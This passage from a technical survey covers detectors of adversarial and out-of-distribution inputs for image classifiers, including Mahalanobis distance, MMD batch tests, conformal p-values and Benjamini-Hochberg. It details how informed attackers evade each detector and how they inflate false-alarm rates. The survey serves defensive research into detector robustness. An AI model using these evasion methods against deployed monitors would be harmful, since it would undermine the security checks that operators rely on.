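A simpler description of normal features needs only an average for each class and one measure of spread. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The covariance records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from class c is

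D_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

where f(x) is the feature vector. The detector flags an image if even its smallest D_c is too large. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where normal images vary little.

Suppose a network has two features and two classes, with the "cat" mean at (3, 0) and the "dog" mean at (−3, 0). Within each class, the standard deviation is 2 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. If the features are Gaussian and the classes are equally common, the "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit should equal 1.5 times the first feature.

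| Features | MSP | Ordinary distance from "cat" mean | Mahalanobis distance from "cat" mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.989 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 0.999 | 2 | 1 |
| (3, 2) | 0.989 | 2 | 4 |

The last two images are equally far from the mean by ordinary distance, but about 61% of normal cats have a Mahalanobis distance above 1 and only about 1 in 3,000 above 4. A threshold that rejects 5% of normal cats is about 2.45, so the detector flags the image at (3, 2) although its MSP is 0.989. The second feature does not help tell cats from dogs, so the classifier does not use it, and an abnormal value there cannot change any score computed from the logits, including energy.

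Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian description with the known result that if each class has Gaussian features and all classes share one covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. However, a softmax classifier can also have features with other distributions. As a check, they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean, and this was about as accurate as the softmax classifier. That shows the class means are well separated, but gives little information about how rare extreme feature values are.

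They improved the detector by taking a weighted sum of the distances at several layers. They also changed each image's pixels slightly to lower its distance before measuring it, which made unfamiliar images easier to tell apart from familiar ones. With a threshold that rejected 5% of CIFAR-10 images, MSP flagged 32.5% of house numbers, the plain distance 54.5% and the full method 96.4%. For images made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which did not try to evade the detector, the full method had a TPR of 95.8% at a 5% FPR.

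### How neighbours fill the space

Ma and colleagues (2018) proposed the best earlier detector in that comparison, which had a TPR of 82.9%. It estimates local intrinsic dimensionality, the number of directions in which the data spread out around a point. If points fill a region of m dimensions evenly, the number within a distance r grows as r to the power m, so doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions. This means that in high dimensions, most neighbours lie almost as far away as the furthest one counted.

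The usual estimate uses the distances r₁ to r_k from the point to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order:

LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]

The estimated dimension is 1.4 for neighbours at distances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and 9.1 for neighbours at 0.8, 0.9 and 1, though real uses need more than three neighbours. Ma and colleagues reasoned that normal images lie on a surface of low dimension, while an attacked image lies off it and has neighbours in many directions, so its estimate should be higher. A trained classifier combines the estimates from several layers.

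### Too unlike one class and too like another

An attacked image may also carry traces of its original class. Miller and colleagues' anomaly test checks whether an image is both too atypical of its predicted class and too typical of some other class.

Suppose the features of normal cat images usually lie about 1.5 from the cat mean and 6 from the dog mean. An attacker alters a picture of a dog until the network labels it "cat", and its features end up 2.3 from the cat mean and 3 from the dog mean. The first distance is high but would pass a threshold of 2.45, so a detector that used this threshold and measured only the distance to the nearest class would miss the attack. A detector that also measured the second distance could catch it, because 3 is far too close to the dog mean for a normal cat image. The second distance adds a constraint to the attack, but an attacker who knows the test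 can still include both distances in the objective.

### Putting the statistic into the attack

The Mahalanobis distance changes smoothly as the features change, and the features change almost everywhere smoothly with the pixels. Its gradient therefore shows an attacker how to alter each pixel to look more normal. With respect to the features, the gradient of D_c is

2 Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

For the image at (3, 2), this is (0, 16), so the distance falls fastest if the attacker lowers the second feature. Doing so does not change the logits. At (3, 1) the distance is 2, which is below the threshold, and the MSP is still 0.989. The second feature made the image detectable, but the attacker can correct it without losing the label because the classifier ignores that feature.

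Real attackers control pixels, so they must multiply this gradient by the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. Standard software does this in one backward pass through the network. Lee and colleagues' detector computes the same kind of gradient when it nudges an image towards the nearest class. Experiments are needed to show whether a small enough pixel change exists.

Carlini and Wagner ran that experiment for the density detector on MNIST. They added a term to their attack, which already penalised the size of the change and the lack of a lead for the target class:

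max{ −log density(x′) − m, 0 }

They set m to the median of −log density over the training images. The term is zero once the attacked image has a higher density than half of the training images, so the attacker gains nothing by making the image more typical than that. The logarithm keeps the term from varying over many orders of magnitude, which would make it hard to balance against the other terms. They first found an ordinary adversarial example and then altered it until the detector accepted it.

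The attack worked, but the average L2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice it. The table compares this result with those for other detectors that Carlini and Wagner evaded on MNIST.

| Detector | Average L2 change |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05 |
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | 2.26 |
| Separate network trained to spot attacks | 2.31 |
| Spread of predictions with random units switched off | 3.68 |
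| Kernel density of features | 3.81 |

On this dataset, the feature statistic resisted attack better than the alternatives. The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10, where attacked images had a higher density than their originals 80% of the time, even though the attacker had ignored the detector. Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite, a lower density for 92.4% of images. They used a different network and a version of the attack that tries to alter few pixels, which moved CIFAR-10 images by an average L2 distance of 2.70. Carlini and Wagner fooled their undefended network with a distance of only about 0.17. The larger change is more likely to push an image's features somewhere unusual, which may explain much of the disagreement.

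MNIST can also make a detector look good for reasons unrelated to attacks. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed another detector, which checked how images vary along their later principal components, the directions in pixel space where normal images vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced its success to the black border around MNIST digits. Border pixels are almost always zero in normal images, but typical attacks change them slightly. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference between normal and attacked images vanished.

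Two detectors that learned from hidden layers also did badly. One applied linear classifiers to the main directions of variation in each layer. Its first stage caught 80% of adversarial images from an older attack with no false positives, but only 56% of CIFAR-10 images from Carlini and Wagner's attack, at an FPR of 40%. The other trained a neural network on an inner layer. It detected simple attacks with 99% probability, but detected Carlini and Wagner's attack only 81% of the time, at an FPR of 28%. When the attacker also targeted the detector, the L2 change needed rose only from 0.169 to 0.227, and the change was still invisible.

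Local intrinsic dimensionality did not hold up either. *Obfuscated Gradients* evaded that detector with adversarial examples to which the classifier gave high confidence.

### Images that no person can recognise

The sharpest contrast between scores and features comes from an unusual attack. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered images so heavily that people could no longer recognise them, while the network kept its original, correct label. The attacker repeatedly lowers the loss on the true class y. If a step leaves the image within an L2 distance r of the original, the attacker pushes it back out to that distance:

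minimise L(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ r

This reverses the usual problem, where the budget is a maximum and the label has to change. In a pilot with five people, recognition of CIFAR-10 images fell from 85% for unaltered images to 8% at the largest alteration. ResNet-18 labelled every altered image correctly, with a confidence near 1.

With thresholds set for an FPR of 5%, MSP and energy flagged none of these images. The Mahalanobis distance in the last hidden layer flagged all of them, even those changed the least. It also flagged 98% of ordinary PGD images, of which MSP again flagged none. The results were nearly the same for a larger network on ImageNet photographs of ten classes. When attackers ignore the detector, using features instead of scores therefore solves a problem that no threshold on MSP or energy could solve.

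The benefit depends on the network, though. When Borji used a small vision transformer instead of ResNet-18, the distance flagged only 1% of the images at the smallest change and 50% at the largest. This agrees with Boughdiri and colleagues' warning that such detectors do not carry over reliably, although the transformer was not particularly deep.

The attacker then added the distance, weighted by λ, to the objective and kept the L2 change at about 12, roughly seven times the largest L2 change the common 8/255 budget allows.

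| λ | Label kept | Flagged by Mahalanobis | Flagged by MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 34% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 1% |

A weight of 0.001 was enough to evade the detector completely, and it did not reduce the attack's success or the size of the change. A second Mahalanobis detector, fitted to different images, also flagged none of the attacked images. Larger weights only weakened the attack, because the network sometimes stopped predicting the intended label. The 0.001 weight also evaded the detector on an adversarially trained network that classified 45% of PGD images correctly.

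Evasion can be harder for other attackers. This attacker could change the image by any amount and, because the label stayed the same, only had to pull the features back towards the class they came from. An ordinary attack has to move the features to another class within a small budget. The MNIST density results show that this can require a visibly larger change. On CIFAR-10, however, Bryniarski and colleagues always evaded Dense Layer Analysis, which also reads internal activations, with a budget of 8/255.

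### Several layers or several detectors

TriScore's three signals did not stop an informed attacker, but statistics from several layers might do better, since each added check shrinks the set of images that pass. Borji tested this with four detectors: the Mahalanobis distance in the last hidden layer, a version with a separate covariance for each class, the distance in an earlier layer, and the angle between an image's feature vector and those of the nearest training images. All had an FPR of 4% to 5% on new images, and none of the three attacks changed any of the network's labels.

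| Attack includes | Last layer, shared covariance | Last layer, separate covariances | Earlier layer | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Distance in last layer | 0% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Distances in both layers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Monitoring a second, earlier layer helped against an attacker who had targeted only the last one, still flagging 22% of the images. Adding that layer's distance to the attack objective removed this protection. The nearest-neighbour detector never flagged anything, so a defender who monitors features must also choose a statistic that changes under the attack.

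The detector with separate covariances did not withstand the adaptive attack when its threshold was set on held-out images. It had first seemed robust, flagging every attacked image at every λ, because Borji had set the threshold on the same images used to fit the covariances. Those images lie closer to the fitted distributions than new ones do, so the threshold was far too strict, and the detector also flagged 77% of new normal images.

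Checking several layers also constrains an attacker less than their number suggests, because each layer is computed from the one before. If an attacker could give an image exactly the same features in an early layer as a normal picture of another class, every later layer and all the logits would match too. This may be hard to do within a small budget, because an early layer keeps more detail about the image, but checking later layers as well would not help against an attacker who managed it. Lee and colleagues' weighted sum is also weak because an unusually good distance in one layer can make up for a poor one in another.

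Detectors built on different principles might complement each other better. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) combined the kernel density detector with two trained networks, one trained on the pixels and one on the output of an inner layer. The system rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. To evade all three on CIFAR-10, the attacker had to raise the average L2 change from 0.11 to 0.18, a change 60% larger but still too small to see.

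Part of the reason is that an image made to evade one detector often evades another. The density detector missed 96% of the images made to evade the pixel network and 92% of those made to evade the inner-layer network. Images made to evade the density detector got past the two networks only 21% and 18% of the time. He and colleagues concluded that the density detector was the weakest of the three and added little to the combination. Their other combinations were no more effective. An ensemble of digit classifiers, each specialised in certain classes, increased the change needed by only 6% over a single classifier.

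Combining detectors also adds false alarms, as combining ten kinds of noise did in the odds test. Three independent detectors that each flag 5% of normal images together flag about 14%, so the defender has to loosen all three thresholds to get back to 5%.

### How much the attacker has to know

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) defend anomaly detection in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*. They accept that an attacker may learn everything about a classifier, but find it less plausible that the attacker also knows the detector deployed with it, which is the usual assumption. They add that a stronger attack, which changes the input more, may be easier to detect.

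Keeping the detector's parameters secret would not have helped in the experiments above. Borji's attacker evaded a Mahalanobis detector fitted to other images. Carlini and Wagner gave their MNIST attacker only 5% of the training images, none of which the defender had used, and the attacker evaded the density detector with no larger change. Both attackers, however, knew which statistic the defender measured.

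Hiding the choice of statistic protects the defender somewhat more. The earlier layer flagged 22% of the images when the attacker had targeted only the last layer, and the two trained networks stopped about four in five images made to evade the density detector. But images made to evade a trained network almost always passed the density detector, so this protection depends heavily on which detector the attacker guesses. An attacker who can submit many images and see which are rejected may also be able to narrow down which statistic the defender uses.

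## What do tests with a guaranteed false-alarm rate promise against an attacker?

Some detectors come with a mathematical guarantee that the probability of a false alarm on a normal input is at most α, a level the defender chooses, such as 5%. The guarantee holds for any classifier and any distribution of normal data, but it covers only normal inputs. A detector that ignored its input and raised an alarm at random 5% of the time would also satisfy it. A test's true-positive rate (TPR), or power, depends on how different attacked inputs look from normal ones, which the attacker controls.

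### Testing a whole batch

A two-sample test compares a batch of new inputs with a sample of normal ones and checks whether both could come from the same distribution. A batch can be unusual even when no single input in it is, for example when 50 images are each slightly brighter than average.

A common measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel k(x, y), which is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a normal sample X and a new batch Y,

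MMD² = (average similarity within X) + (average similarity within Y) − 2 · (average similarity between X and Y)

If both samples come from the same distribution, inputs resemble the other sample as much as their own, and MMD² is close to 0. Suppose σ is 1, the normal sample is {0, 1} and the new batch is {2, 3}. The average similarity is 0.607 within each sample and 0.222 between them, so MMD² is 0.77.

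A permutation test turns this number into a decision:

1. Compute MMD² for the two samples.
2. Pool all the inputs, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute MMD² again. Repeat this many times.
3. The p-value is the share of splits with an MMD² at least as large as the original one. Raise an alarm if it is at most α.

There are three ways to split the four numbers into pairs, and their MMD² estimates, which can be negative, are 0.77, −0.12 and −0.65. The original split has the largest value, so its p-value is 1/3, the smallest possible with three splits. A test with two inputs on each side can therefore never raise an alarm at the 5% level. With four inputs on each side there are 35 splits, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/35, or 2.9%.

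The guarantee comes from the shuffling. If all the inputs are independent and come from one distribution, each split is equally likely to have been the original. The original therefore lands among the most extreme 5% of splits at most 5% of the time.

### A dispute over the batch test

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, applied this test to handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. They found that about 50 attacked inputs were often enough to raise an alarm. The test cannot tell which inputs in the batch an attacker altered, so they also trained the classifier with an extra class for attacked inputs. Carlini and Wagner later evaded this defence on MNIST with little extra change to the image.

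Grosse and colleagues argued that attacked inputs must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. This argument shows at most that some difference exists, and detecting a small one may require an enormous batch of inputs. They tested existing attacks, none of which was designed to keep the difference small. They concede in a footnote that attacks based on optimisation defeat the approach, although these take more computation.

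The footnote refers to Carlini and Wagner, who ran the test on batches of attacked images and found that it usually raised no alarm. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and got the same result. One of the six was the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that Grosse and colleagues had detected on their own data, so the type of data may explain part of the disagreement, as it did for the density detector.

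Gao and colleagues nevertheless blamed the way others had used the test rather than MMD itself. They named three problems:

- A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels treats all differences between images alike, so it needs many images to find a difference that matters to the classifier.
- Earlier users had not tuned the kernel's width σ, which strongly affects the power of the test.
- Attacked images may depend on one another, for example when an attacker makes four versions of the same photograph.

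The false-alarm guarantee can fail when the images in a batch are not independent. If a batch contains four near-copies of each image, shuffling it with the comparison sample separates the copies, which makes the original split look extreme even if both come from the same source. Gao and colleagues found that the false-alarm rate for such batches rose above the chosen 5%. Harmless data, such as successive frames from one video, could cause the same problem.

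Their remedy is the semantic-aware MMD test, or SAMMD. It uses the kernel

k(x, y) = [ (1 − ε₀) · κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε₀ ] · q(x, y)

where φ(x) is the list of features just before the network's final layer, κ and q are Gaussian kernels on the features and on the pixels, and ε₀ is a number between 0 and 1. The defender uses half of the batch to choose ε₀ and the two kernel widths so that the test has as much power as possible, and runs the test on the other half. To handle dependence, SAMMD replaces the shuffling with random weights that change gradually from one input to the next.

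SAMMD had the highest power of the tests that Gao and colleagues compared, across six attacks and budgets from 6/255 to 20/255. They also tried MMD with two feature statistics, the Mahalanobis distance and local intrinsic dimensionality, but excluded both versions from the remaining comparisons because these raised false alarms on normal images far more than 5% of the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about SAMMD. They assumed that the attacker could target only a version with fixed settings, because the defender tunes the kernel on the batch after the attack. Ordinary PGD fooled the network every time. When the attacker also tried to lower the test statistic, only 61% of the images fooled the network, and the test still detected the batches. They concluded that attacking the test makes the images less able to mislead the classifier. But the attack may have done poorly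 on both goals because it was badly designed. Tuning the kernel also helps only if the attacked batch still differs from normal images in a way the kernel can detect.

### Making a whole batch look normal

The statistical indistinguishability attack tries to remove the difference itself. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, optimise a whole batch of images together. The attacker starts from normal images x₁ to x_m, chooses a wrong target class Tⱼ for each, and looks for the changes Δⱼ that minimise

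γ · Σᵢ MMDᵢ(G, attacked batch) + Σⱼ L(xⱼ + Δⱼ, Tⱼ)

Here G is a guide set of normal images that the network assigns to the target classes, and MMDᵢ compares the features of the two sets in layer i. The loss L is low when the network predicts the target class. The weight γ plays the same role as λ in attacks on single images. Kaya and colleagues average the first term over three guide sets to keep the batch from imitating only one of them. They minimise the objective with 200 steps of PGD and an L∞ budget of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255.

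Optimising the images together matters because a batch can be abnormal even if each image in it is normal. Logit mimicry, for example, moves every image's logits towards the average for its new class. Each image then looks typical, but a batch of them would vary too little. The second term of the MMD formula grows when the attacked images resemble one another, so minimising the MMD pushes them apart as well as pulling them towards the guide images.

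Kaya and colleagues tested this with an older attack that matches the features of each image to those of a single guide image. The attack evades detectors that examine one image at a time, but MMD tests at most of the network's layers flagged more than 60% of its 100-image batches.

The attacker also has to match all the layers. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, Kaya and colleagues first matched only the layer that SAMMD uses. SAMMD then flagged 1% of batches of 100, but tests on most earlier layers still flagged 80% to 100%. When they matched only the fifth layer, a test on that layer flagged 3% of batches, while a test on the fourteenth layer flagged all of them. When they matched every layer, no test on any layer flagged more than 3% of batches, and 97% of the images still got their target label.

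The table gives the results for this network at three values of γ.

| Weight γ | Images given the target label | Batches of 300 flagged by SAMMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

At γ = 32, the test flags about 5% of attacked batches, which is the false-alarm rate allowed for normal ones, and the attacker loses only 3% of the images. So Gao and colleagues' conclusion that evasion weakens the attack holds only when the attacker puts too much weight on evasion.

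The next table covers three networks and two datasets. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs. The third column gives the detection rate at the layer that detected the most batches.

| Dataset and network | Target label | Best layer, batches of 300 | SAMMD, batches of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 97% | 7% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 94% | 4% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 100% | 9% | 1% |
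| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 100% | 6% | 2% |

SAMMD detected every batch of ordinary PGD images with only 30 images, so the attack causes these failures, not a shortage of data. Changing the statistic did not help either, since a classifier trained to tell attacked images from normal ones flagged at most 6% of batches on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50.

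A defender can still catch the attack in some circumstances. With 2,000 attacked images, half for tuning and half for testing, SAMMD flagged 78% of batches at a false-alarm rate of 4%. Few defenders could collect that many attacked images before acting. On an adversarially trained network, only 42% of the attacked images got their target label, and SAMMD flagged 37% of batches of 300. Raising the budget to 0.07 increased the attack's success rate to 82% and the detection rate to 46%.

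The attack is also much weaker without access to the defender's network. Kaya and colleagues made attack images using one network and tried them on another. The second network gave 24% to 46% of them the target label, and the test on its best layer flagged 84% to 99% of batches of 100. With batches of 50, the test flagged only 19% to 60%, but it flagged almost every batch of PGD images that fooled the second network about as often.

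These experiments favour the defender in one respect, because every image in the batch is attacked. If only a share π of the batch comes from the attacker, the difference between the two distributions is multiplied by π, and MMD² by π². With one attacked image in ten, MMD² is a hundredth as large, and the test needs roughly a hundred times as many images to detect the difference. An attacker who can spread attacks among ordinary traffic may therefore avoid detection without matching any distribution.

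The same attack works against monitors that were not designed to resist attackers. Many systems use two-sample tests to detect changes in their data, such as those caused by weather. Kaya and colleagues added artificial snow to Tiny-ImageNet photographs, and a test detected the change every time with batches of 100. After they altered the snowy images to match the features of clear ones, the test flagged none, even with batches of 300. They also disguised photographs of house numbers as CIFAR-10 images with a budget of only 0.01. To catch 95% of the house numbers, a detector based on the energy score then had to reject 95% of the normal images, compared with 19% before the attack.

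### Matching the frequencies of predicted classes

A simpler batch test needs no features. The defender counts how often the classifier predicts each class and raises an alarm if the frequencies change. In *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) show that four standard attacks on a classifier of spoken commands change these frequencies considerably. They also describe how an attacker can keep the frequencies constant or give them any other values.

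The attacker chooses each input's target class at random, with probabilities that depend on its current class. If pᵢ is the normal frequency of class i and tᵢⱼ is the probability of moving an input from class i to class j, the new frequency of class j is

p̃ⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢ · tᵢⱼ

The attacker sets the frequencies p̃ⱼ, then uses linear programming to find the probabilities tᵢⱼ that make tᵢᵢ, the probability of leaving an input in its own class, as small as possible.

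Suppose a classifier normally predicts "yes" for 50% of recordings, "no" for 30% and "stop" for 20%. An attacker alters the recordings so that 60% of the "yes" predictions become "no", the other 40% become "stop", and every "no" and "stop" prediction becomes "yes". The classifier still predicts each word in the same proportion, but every prediction is now wrong.

The attacker can change every label and keep the class frequencies the same only if no class has more than half of the inputs. If 70% of the recordings are normally "yes", the other classes have room for only 30%, so at least 40% of the recordings must keep the label "yes". If the perturbations must be small, the attacker may also be unable to move some recordings to some classes. In that case, Vadillo and colleagues choose among the classes within reach and rescale the probabilities. They report that they could closely approximate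 any set of frequencies while still fooling the classifier at a high rate.

Class frequencies also offer little extra protection to a defender who already uses MMD. Kaya and colleagues' tests compare the batch with images that have the same mix of predicted classes, which removes class frequencies from the comparison. Without this matching, a harmless batch of only horses, for example, would raise an alarm.

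### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value gives a similar guarantee for a single input. The defender computes a score for each of n normal inputs that the classifier did not train on, called calibration inputs. For a new input, let c be the number of calibration scores that are at least as extreme as its own. Then

p = (1 + c) / (n + 1)

If the new input is normal and comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. With 99 calibration scores, p is 0.05 or less when the new score is among the five most extreme of the 100, and the chance of that is 5%.

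Suppose the score is the MSP, where a lower value is more suspicious, and the five lowest MSPs among the 99 calibration inputs are 0.38, 0.44, 0.51, 0.56 and 0.60. If an attacked image has an MSP of 0.58, four calibration scores are at least as low, so its p-value is 0.05 and the detector rejects it. If the attacker raises the MSP to 0.60, five calibration scores are at least as low, so the p-value is 0.06 and the detector accepts the image.

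The rule is thus a threshold on the MSP, with a precise way of choosing the threshold. Anything that raises the MSP also raises the p-value. An image from ordinary PGD with an MSP of 1 gets a p-value of 1, the most normal value possible. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which covers only inputs from the same source as the calibration data. A p-value of 0.6 does not mean that the input has a 60% chance of being normal.

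Even for normal inputs, the guarantee is an average over calibration sets. With 99 calibration scores, a particular detector's true false-alarm rate is typically between 3% and 7%. Statisticians can adjust the p-values so that the guarantee holds with high probability for a given calibration set, but it still covers only normal data.

### Many p-values at once

A defender who tests many inputs has a further problem: if abnormal inputs are rare, most alarms can be false even at a low false-positive rate. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average share of alarms that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen level q:

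1. Sort the N p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest position i at which the i-th p-value is at most i · q / N.
3. Flag the inputs with the i smallest p-values.

The limit rises with each position, so a p-value that would not count alone can count if many others are small too. This makes the procedure good at finding groups of abnormal inputs, but it also lets one p-value affect the decision on all the others.

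Suppose there are ten inputs, q is 0.1, nine p-values are 0.095 and the tenth is 0.5. The limit rises to 0.09 at the ninth position and 0.10 at the tenth, so every p-value is above its limit and the procedure flags nothing. If an attacker changes the 0.5 to 0, the nine values of 0.095 move up to positions two to ten. The last of them is now below its limit of 0.10, so the procedure flags all ten inputs.

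The example also works in reverse. If one p-value is 0 and the other nine are 0.095, an attacker who raises the 0 to 0.5 stops the test from flagging any of the ten inputs. The published attacks described here are designed only to cause false alarms.

Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, studied an attacker who sees all the p-values, knows which inputs are normal and can change c of the values. Their method takes the c normal inputs with the largest p-values and lowers them just enough to make the list of flagged inputs as long as possible. They proved that this raises the FDR by exactly the average of

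c / (number of inputs flagged after the attack)

provided that at least c normal inputs have p-values of q or more, and otherwise the attacker does nothing. If the procedure reliably flags 100 truly abnormal inputs and the attacker changes five p-values, the increase is at most 5/105, or about five percentage points. If it would otherwise flag nothing, a single change can produce a list in which every alarm is false.

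The table shows their simulations with 900 normal and 100 abnormal inputs and q = 0.1. Each column gives the distance between the average scores of normal and abnormal inputs, in standard deviations. Without an attack, the FDR is 0.09.

| P-values changed | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

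In the first column, abnormal inputs are indistinguishable from normal ones, and the procedure flags nothing 90% of the time. Changing one p-value there raises the FDR to 0.99, but it adds only about 1.1 alarms on average, which take an analyst little time to check. With a distance of 2, changing ten p-values adds 17 alarms on average, so the attack also triggers alarms on inputs that the attacker never touched.

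Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real credit card data, with 900 genuine and 100 fraudulent transactions in each test. Changing 20 of the 1,000 p-values raised the FDR from 0.09 to 0.31 and the average number of flagged transactions from 58 to 89. They assume throughout that the attacker can set p-values directly, but a real attacker has to alter a transaction and see what p-value results. They expect an attacker who doesn't know which inputs are normal to do nearly as well by picking large p-values at random, because at least 90% of the inputs in a typical large-scale test are normal.

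### AdaDetect under attack

AdaDetect combines these methods. It trains a classifier to distinguish known normal inputs from a mixture of calibration inputs and new ones, and uses the classifier's output as the score. It then computes conformal p-values and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Training doesn't use information about which inputs in the mixture are for calibration, so the classifier treats them the same as normal new inputs. This preserves the guarantee on the FDR.

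Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection*, attacked the data instead of the p-values. They first considered an attacker who knows every true label and every detail of AdaDetect, and who alters a fixed number a of the normal inputs so that they look abnormal. If m is the number of new inputs, m₀ of them are normal and R is the number flagged after the attack, they proved that

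FDR ≤ (m₀ − a) / m · α + a · (average of 1/R)

where 1/R counts as 1 if the detector flags nothing. The first term covers the normal inputs that the attacker left alone, for which the original guarantee survives. The second covers the altered ones and has the same form as the increase in Chen and colleagues' result.

With a level of 0.1 and 1,000 inputs, of which 900 are normal and 200 of those are altered, the first term of the bound is 0.07. If AdaDetect flags the 100 abnormal inputs and the 200 altered ones, the second term is 200/300, or 0.67, so the bound is about 0.74. In their simulations with independent Gaussian data, the FDR was 0.08 before the attack, 0.11 with 10 altered inputs, 0.36 with 50 and 0.67 with 200. The FDR of 0.67 is consistent with AdaDetect flagging every altered input.

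The bound also shows how many altered inputs AdaDetect can tolerate. In a similar simulation with 1,000 inputs, AdaDetect keeps the FDR at or below 0.1 if the attacker alters at most one input when 100 are abnormal, four when 200 are, and nine when 300 are.

A more realistic attacker does not know the true labels or how AdaDetect works, but can submit all the new inputs and see which ones it flags. The attacker trains a substitute classifier on these decisions, picks unflagged inputs close to AdaDetect's limit, and alters them until the substitute classifies them as abnormal. Zhang and colleagues tested this on four datasets with 100 abnormal inputs in 1,000 and 200 altered ones. The table gives results for the Boundary Attack, an established method that needs only a classifier's labels.

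| Data | FDR before | FDR after | Estimated bound | Abnormal inputs found, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card transactions | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 78% | 95% |
| Space shuttle readings | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 84% | 96% |
| Network connections | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 88% | 96% |
| Mammogram features | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 48% | 78% |

The proof does not cover this attacker, but the false discovery rate (FDR) stayed below the estimated bound in each case. With only 10 altered inputs, the FDR was between 0.07 and 0.10, so the attacker must control a sizeable share of the data to do serious damage.

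AdaDetect found more of the abnormal inputs after the attack than before. Zhang and colleagues explain that some of the inputs the attacker chose near the limit were abnormal, and altering them made them easier to flag. The longer list of alarms also relaxes the Benjamini-Hochberg limit for the other inputs. A defender who measured only the share of abnormal inputs caught would conclude that the detector had improved. Like the RedHerring attack on text detectors, this attack does harm by wasting the time of the people who check the alarms.

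The attack also worked on an earlier conformal method by Bates and colleagues, which learns its score from normal data alone. On credit card data, the FDR rose from 0.08 to between 0.45 and 0.48. With the adjustment that makes the guarantee hold for a given calibration set, the FDR rose from 0.09 to between 0.41 and 0.45. The stronger guarantee gave almost no extra protection because the altered inputs no longer come from the same source as the calibration data.

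### Extending the guarantee to altered inputs

A defender could try to restore the guarantee by calibrating on altered inputs. Li (2026) studies this for language models that classify network traffic, in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*. The method outputs a set of labels instead of a p-value, and guarantees that the coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label, is at least, say, 90%. The guarantee fails if the defender calibrates on clean traffic and an attacker then changes features such as packet counts.

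If the defender knows how the attacker changes the traffic and can draw random examples of such changes, calibrating on those examples restores the coverage. But it can do so by making the prediction sets larger, and a set that lists every label is useless. For any other attack, Li proves that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the calibration scores and the attacked scores, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. An attacker who repeatedly queried the model's score lowered coverage by up to 19 percentage points, so the distance in that case was at least 0.19. If an attacker can make the two distributions completely different, the bound guarantees no coverage.

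Li's second method computes the score only from features that the attacker cannot change, such as those that the remote host determines. The attack therefore doesn't change the score, and the guarantee holds for attacked traffic as well as clean traffic. In 180 attempts on three language models, the attacker never changed these features. The defender also has to drop every feature, such as packet rate, that can be calculated from one the attacker controls. When Li left those in, the attack still reduced coverage by 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

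The restriction lowered accuracy on clean traffic by 7 to 14 percentage points. It also requires a reliable list of what the attacker can change. In the image attacks, the attacker may alter every pixel, so there are no features the attacker can't change.

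## Can a detector be trained to withstand attackers who know it?

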